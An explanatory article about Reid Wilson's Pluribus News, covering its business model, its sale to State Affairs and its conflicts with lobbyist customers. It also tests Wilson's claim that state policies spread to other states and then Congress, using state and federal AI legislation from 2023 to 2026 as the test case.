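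In the summer of 2023, Wilson went to NCSL's annual meeting in Indianapolis and invited every state legislator in the country to book a slot with him through an online calendar. About 35 did. He asked them what was on their minds, and expected his notes to supply stories for two or three months. This was an efficient way for a small newsroom to learn what was coming. But he thought he had met more members of minority parties than of majorities, because they had few other ways to get attention, and minority members have a harder time passing bills. Finding stories this way also makes a reporter depend on the people he is supposed to be watching. Wilson clearly likes them, and he contrasted their "raw, unfiltered excitement" about their bills with the talking points he gets from Congress.

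### One morning's newsletter

*Pluribus AM*, Pluribus News' daily newsletter, is the kind of tip sheet Wilson learned to make at The Hotline. The August 20, 2025, edition has 17 short items, nearly all credited to other publications. The first item, the only one credited to Pluribus News, is about several states, including California, Colorado and Maryland, that were preparing to replace part of the federal health insurance subsidies due to expire at the end of the year. None of the states could afford to replace all the money.

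The other top stories include the Texas House's plan to vote that day on new congressional maps, a lawsuit by California Republicans over their state's redistricting, and a Michigan bill against sexual deepfakes. An item on California's attempt to define "ultraprocessed foods" mentions that Idaho, Tennessee and Texas have also been moving against them, the kind of context from other states that Pluribus exists to provide and a Sacramento paper might leave out.

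The next section covers politics and business and includes a poll that put Abigail Spanberger ahead by 46 to 39 percent in the race for governor of Virginia. The newsletter also reports that Missouri has a new attorney general, and that five of the last ten people to hold the job became senators and two became governors. It then lists some numbers, such as the $177 million that the Iowa State Fair adds to the state's economy. A section called "Off The Wall" features a British man who rides 55 roller coasters in a week. The edition ends with a quotation about falling Democratic voter registration.

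The newsletter puts an R or a D after elected officials' names and takes no side. Someone who reads the news all day would learn little from any single item, but the newsletter saves its readers from looking in a dozen places, much as The Hotline did in 1987.

### Joining State Affairs

Three of the top stories that morning came from State Affairs, which by then was probably already Pluribus's parent company or about to be. Evan Burns and Jamie Roberts Seltzer founded State Affairs, which has grown partly by taking over established statehouse publications. Gongwer News Service (2023), which covers Michigan and Ohio, announced an "affiliation" with State Affairs that July. Inside INdiana Business' *Howey Politics sold to digital news startup State Affairs* reported that Brian Howey had sold his Indiana newsletter to the company for an undisclosed sum, partly so it could continue after he retired.

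State Affairs announced that Pluribus "is now part of State Affairs" in an undated notice that gave no price, and neither company appears to have published the date or price elsewhere. The move happened between August 2023, when Wilson was still running Pluribus on his own, and September 18, 2025, by which time State Affairs had a page for Pluribus on its website.

It is also unclear who legally owns Pluribus. Its "About Us" page still names CPR Media Inc., "solely owned by Reid Wilson," but the page looks out of date because it lists the original staff and does not mention State Affairs. An outright sale seems the most likely explanation, but the Gongwer announcement shows that State Affairs has also described its deals in looser terms.

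Wilson is now general manager of enterprise news at State Affairs, a title the company doesn't explain. Journalists use "enterprise" for stories that reporters dig up themselves, but State Affairs also uses it for the service it sells to large organizations that follow all 50 states, and it has a separate general manager of "Enterprise." The Pluribus page of State Affairs still lists Trygstad as managing editor and the four original reporters, along with Emma Kinery, who covers financial technology.

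Pluribus gives its new owner national reach. State Affairs lists newsrooms for 14 states, some very old, such as State House News Service in Massachusetts, founded in 1894. Another is the Arizona Capitol Times, which Wilson had praised on the podcast as an example of good local coverage. Pluribus is the only one of State Affairs' newsrooms that covers every state. An apparent draft of State Affairs' *Subscribe to your statehouse* page offers Pluribus to customers in states without a State Affairs newsroom for $145.83 a month, billed annually, or about $1,750 a year. That is a small fraction of what an office paid for The Hotline in 2010, though an office membership covered more than one reader.

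News is now only part of what the company sells. In July 2026 State Affairs (2026) announced that it had raised $70 million in total, from investors including Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures and Marcus Brauchli, a former executive editor of the Post. It described itself as a technology company. Its reporters write more than 2,000 articles a month, which feed an AI system that tracks bills and hearings for subscribers. The company argues that its customers need this tracking because legislatures introduced 135,500 bills in 2025, up 55 percent from 2024. Part of that increase comes from the calendar, because Texas and a few other states hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and many legislatures carry bills over from the first year of a two-year term to the second.

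### Selling to lobbyists

Most of the people on Wilson's list of possible customers try to influence legislation for a living, and advertisers can pay to reach the legislators they want to persuade. At a 2023 conference, Wilson discussed the rise in state lobbying spending from $1.75 billion in 2015 to $2.21 billion in 2021, according to CSG Midwest, part of an association of state governments. On the podcast he said that the roughly $2.2 billion covered only the 27 states with disclosure rules like the federal ones. He guessed that interest groups were spending about as much on the states as on Washington.

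Wilson concluded that "somebody has got to be watching them." He also said that the vast majority of lobbyists are fantastic and that everybody deserves an advocate. This is a good reason to report on lobbyists, but it leaves open how an outlet should do so when they are also its customers.

State Affairs says in its published rules that its reporters cover "policy outcomes, not political sides," and that it has no endorsements or opinion section, although the old Pluribus page invites readers to submit op-eds. These rules protect readers from party bias, which Wilson already had a business reason to avoid, but they do not address advertisers.

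State Affairs offers to help those advertisers "influence state policy at every stage" and lists Pluribus first among its publications. It says the advocacy teams at PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group, and Duke Energy, a utility, trust it. For clients who want more than banner ads, its *state policy impact suite* includes an "Advocacy Desk" that writes sponsored material in a style meant for legislators. Pluribus has one reporter covering health care and another covering energy, so PhRMA and Duke Energy have a direct interest in their work.

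In its advertising pitch, the company claims an audience of more than 250,000, including over 7,000 legislators, which would be about 95 percent of all state legislators. In its funding announcement, it says that a third of state and federal elected officials actively use its platform. Both claims could be true, since someone can receive a newsletter without using the platform.

There is no evidence that an advertiser has changed a story at Pluribus. Its subscribers also give it some protection, because they work for opposing sides. A hospital lobbyist and an insurance lobbyist who read the same slanted article will both notice, and either can cancel. That should keep the reporting accurate, but it does less to prevent omissions, since neither lobbyist is likely to complain that Pluribus has published too little about how lobbyists get their way.

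Stateline avoids this problem by running no advertisements and accepting no corporate donations or underwriting. It is free to read and is funded by individual gifts and institutional grants. In 2023 the Pew Charitable Trusts transferred it, with a $3 million grant, to States Newsroom, a nonprofit network that then had about 180 journalists. States Newsroom publicly lists every donation over $500. In November 2026 the network, which now has 39 state outlets, said that it would put Stateline into a new National Desk, according to Editor & Publisher's *Jane Norman promoted to lead States Newsroom's new National Desk*.

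Foundations that fund nonprofit news have their own priorities and can stop giving. The Hopewell Fund, a progressive group, helped States Newsroom get started, and Nieman Lab described the network's commentary as often left-leaning, though it runs separately from the news. But anyone in Des Moines can read Stateline for free, while Pluribus, at the draft price, would cost them about $1,750 a year unless they worked in the legislature.

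## Wilson's claim that policy spreads from the states to Congress, and the case of AI laws

Wilson built Pluribus News partly on a prediction, stated on its "About Us" page, that a policy from Sacramento, Austin or Albany will reach 25 other states within a year and Congress a year later. He gave a longer timeline in a July 2023 speech to Midwestern legislators, saying federal policy would follow "in a few years," according to CSG Midwest's *Policy breakthroughs are continuing in states amid a deep national partisan divide* (2023).

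Wilson claims both that states copy one another quickly and that Congress later adopts what they have tried. He made a separate claim when he started "Read In" at the Post, that people can compare the effects of Republican and Democratic policies because different states try them. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

Wilson told Peck that "good public policy transmits like a virus, and so does bad policy," and gave several examples. Bills on transgender rights and critical race theory, an academic approach to studying racism, spread between states "like wildfire." Welfare reform, the Massachusetts health law and criminal justice reform began in the states and became major achievements for Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Donald Trump, respectively.

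### How states copy each other

Political scientists call this spread policy diffusion. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives three reasons for it: competition, learning and imitation. A state competes when it cuts a tax because its neighbor did, learns when its legislators check how a law worked elsewhere, and imitates when they copy a state they admire without waiting for results. Officials, activists and businesspeople who work in several states carry the ideas between them.

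In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2025), the economists DellaVigna and Kim studied 602 state policies over seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, a state was most likely to adopt a policy if nearby states, or states whose voters had similar preferences, already had it. Since 2000, the best predictor has been whether other states run by the same party have adopted the policy. States also adopt policies faster than they used to.

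In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Kim (2022) reported that shared party control predicted adoption even after they accounted for voters' political preferences. So the pattern does not arise only because conservative voters everywhere want similar laws. In ProMarket, an economics website, they acknowledged that the pattern could still have causes other than polarization.

Their findings support Wilson on speed, but they also suggest that many laws will spread to about half the states and then stop. His best example, school vouchers, fits this pattern. Vouchers are public money that parents can spend on private education. In a podcast interview with Chuck Todd, *Zohran Mamdani’s Win Is A Political Earthquake* (2025), Wilson said their expansion was the first trend Pluribus followed. He said Iowa began the push and about two dozen states followed, most recently Texas. Iowa's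 governor signed its law in January 2023, so the spread took nearly two and a half years, not one. Iowa also wasn't really first. Todd pointed out that Jeb Bush had promoted vouchers in Florida long before, and Arizona had opened its program to every student in 2022.

Wilson also told Todd that universal vouchers were costing small states such as Iowa and Arkansas $50 million to $70 million more than they had budgeted, and that Utah families could spend voucher money on ski passes. Legislators were going back to tighten the rules. If states mainly learned from each other's results, news like this should have slowed later adopters. But in Texas, vouchers passed after Governor Greg Abbott spent heavily to defeat Republican legislators who opposed them, which looks more like party pressure than learning.

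The bills on transgender rights and critical race theory are weaker evidence. Wilson told Peck that 20 to 30 states had bills within a week of the issues appearing on Fox News, but bills on critical race theory took several months in 2021 to reach that many states. Many of these bills never became law. The policy on critical race theory also spread from Washington to the states. Trump issued an order against "divisive concepts" in federal training in September 2020, and several states borrowed its language.

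Wilson himself told the Midwestern legislators that he had an "increasing sense" that Washington's partisanship was creeping into the states, according to CSG Midwest, and said he hoped they would fight it. But he told Todd that a liberal from Maryland and a conservative from Utah can have a pleasant conversation about education policy at a conference because they will never run against each other.

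### From the states to Congress

DellaVigna and Kim studied how states copy each other, so their work cannot show how often Congress follows the states. But Wilson's examples are easy to date.

Wisconsin began its welfare experiments in the late 1980s, and Clinton signed the federal welfare law in 1996. States needed waivers from federal rules to run many of these experiments, so Washington was involved well before Congress adopted the idea. Texas legislators chose treatment programs over new prisons in 2007, eleven years before Trump signed the First Step Act, the federal criminal justice law. Massachusetts passed its health law in 2006, and the Affordable Care Act followed in 2010. This was the quickest of the three, but it skipped a step in Wilson's sequence because Congress took the idea from one state instead of 26. No other state had adopted the whole Massachusetts package by then,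 and California's attempt at something similar failed in 2008.

Vouchers come closer to his timetable. In July 2025, about two and a half years after Iowa's law, Congress created a federal tax credit for donations to groups that help pay for private schooling. But Arizona had introduced a state tax credit of that kind in 1997, 28 years before Congress acted. Most policies have several possible starting points, and choosing the latest one makes Congress appear to move quickly.

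A larger problem with the examples is selection bias. Wilson started with well-known federal laws and looked back for their origins in the states, a method that can only find successes. Vermont passed a law in 2011 to create a publicly financed health system for all its residents, then abandoned the plan in 2014, and few people outside the state remember it. Colorado and Washington voted to legalize recreational marijuana in 2012. By the end of 2023, 24 states had legalized it, but Congress had not. A fair test would take every law the states passed in one year and count how many reached other states and Congress over the next ten.

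The count would probably be low, because most bills fail in their own state before another state can copy them. The Institute for Family Studies, citing the government affairs firm MultiState, reports that states enacted only 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, about 12 percent. Only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies.

A weaker form of Wilson's claim is still useful to his readers. A lobbyist who wants to know what Congress might consider in five years should probably watch the states, even if most state policies never reach Congress.

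### Comparing red and blue states

The phrase "laboratories of democracy" goes back to a 1932 dissent by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that one state could try social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country. Wilson often uses the idea, including in a Cook Political Report conversation with Amy Walter, his predecessor at The Hotline.

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who gets the treatment, but states choose their own laws, and their reasons may also affect the results. If a Democratic state has longer life expectancy than a Republican one, the cause might be its health policy, but it might also be higher incomes, less smoking or something that happened fifty years ago.

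Economists often deal with this by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose reading scores rise by five points in states that adopt vouchers and by three points in states that don't. The estimated effect of vouchers is then two points. This estimate is right only if scores would have risen equally in both groups without vouchers. If the voucher states also changed how their schools teach reading that year, the estimate includes the effect of that change.

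When states copy laws from other states run by the same party, it is harder to isolate the effects of any one law, because a state that adopts one of its party's laws is likely to adopt several others around the same time. When states mostly copied their neighbors, a regional event such as a factory closing could affect every state with the law, and its effects could be mistaken for the law's.

Some comparisons are safer than others. Iowa's budget is enough to show that a voucher program cost more than planned, but finding out whether the children read better takes a good study.

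### What Pluribus has reported on AI bills

State laws on AI are a good test of Wilson's claim because they are recent and Pluribus News followed them as they developed. On January 21, 2025, Austin Jenkins reported that legislators had already filed more than 300 AI bills in 36 states. *Five ways states want to regulate AI in 2025* (2025), a summary by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose chairman Jenkins quoted, lists the types of bills Jenkins found. Some would make companies liable for harm, some would require disclosure, and others would target discrimination by automated systems or harmful content such as deepfakes. Broader bills covered many issues at once, including a 44-page one from the Texas Republican Giovanni Capriglione.

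By June the number of bills had exceeded 1,000, and Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulations. That month, Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* covered an online press conference where eight Republican state legislators opposed the plan. Senator Heidi Balderree of Utah called the states "learning laboratories," and Representative Brandon Guffey of South Carolina said that if the moratorium passed, he would pass AI regulations just to challenge it in court. The article also quoted NetChoice, a tech industry group, which argued that a pause would give Congress room to write consistent national rules.

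In a conversation with Todd on June 26, 2025, Wilson said he thought the moratorium would probably fall because of the outcry from the states, where he described AI regulation as a bipartisan cause. He said OpenAI, Meta and Google were spending a lot of money lobbying, mostly against state bills, through a liberal group in California and a conservative one in Texas. He was fairly hopeful about AI in government. He thought it could speed up tasks such as renewing driver's licenses as baby boomers retire, provided there were protections against discrimination. He also expected legislators to start ending tax breaks for data centers because of the cost.

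Wilson appears to have stated no public view on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

He called rules against algorithmic discrimination the "low hanging fruit" of AI policy. By this he meant requiring human review before an AI system denies someone housing or medical care. But broader laws against AI discrimination did not spread easily. Colorado passed the first comprehensive law on high-risk AI systems in 2024, and 25 other states did not follow. A year after Wilson spoke, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that legislators had stepped back from wide-ranging bills, including ones that would hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them.

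Laws on frontier models, the largest and most powerful AI systems, have spread somewhat better. According to LexisNexis, Pluribus quoted the political scientist Thad Kousser in 2024 as saying that what Sacramento did would "shape so many other states." He was talking about a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed. California and New York each passed a narrower law in 2025. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026) found that bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah built on those two laws and added protections for children.

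This is real copying, and it crossed party lines, unlike much of the copying DellaVigna and Kim found in the years since 2000. Republicans run the legislatures of Tennessee and Utah, but their legislators borrowed from California and New York. The Illinois legislature passed its version almost unanimously, according to AP, and added a requirement that AI companies hire an independent auditor. Still, four states with bills and one new law fall far short of 25.

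Chatbot rules moved faster. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, which represents startups, counts chatbot bills in 34 states and about a dozen new laws. The parties did differ over how to enforce these rules. MLex, a regulatory news service, found that Republican-led states relied on their attorneys general, while Democrats let consumers sue.

Whether Wilson's figure of 25 states holds for AI therefore depends on what counts as the same policy. Legislatures in 40 states enacted some kind of AI law in 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures analysis reported by LexisNexis (2025). AI legislation spread to most of the country in a year or two, but no particular law spread that widely.

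### Washington's attempt to stop the states

Wilson's slogan does not account for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress can override state laws without adopting any of them, and the moratorium would have done roughly that.

Supporters of a single national rule have a reasonable case. Engine notes that a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations, which a large company can meet more easily. Opponents answered that Congress had passed no comparable rules, so a moratorium would leave much of the industry unregulated for a decade.

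On July 1, 2025, five days after Wilson's prediction, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from Trump's budget bill, partly because Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee turned against a compromise she had sponsored. She said states should keep their power to protect children and creators until Congress passed its own protections (Center for American Progress, 2025). She had a state law to defend, which Tennessee had passed a year earlier to stop AI from copying singers' voices. Wilson credited the states, citing a bipartisan letter from a couple of hundred legislators. That is fair, though Pluribus News reported that a Washington nonprofit, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had coordinated the letter.

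Trump tried again on December 11, 2025, with an executive order. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal grants, including broadband money. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, a Democrat who was preparing a new AI bill, said the order "doesn't change my plans," according to Pluribus News' *States push back on Trump AI executive order*. Six months later, AP found no indication that the White House had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money, and legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

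Meanwhile, people writing federal bills were borrowing from state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared a 2026 federal draft with the California and New York laws and found the same key terms, with a few differences in definition. For example, the state laws count harm as a catastrophe only if it comes from a single incident, a condition the draft dropped. This is good evidence for Wilson's view that state laws give Congress something to work from.

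By December 4, 2026, three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They go well beyond the California and New York laws, which mainly require companies to write and follow their own safety plans. Hashim and colleagues say one of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would in effect formalize the Trump administration's existing practice of approving models before release, so at least one of the main ideas came from Washington.

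None of the three had become law. If Congress keeps to Wilson's timetable, it will adopt California's approach in 2027.
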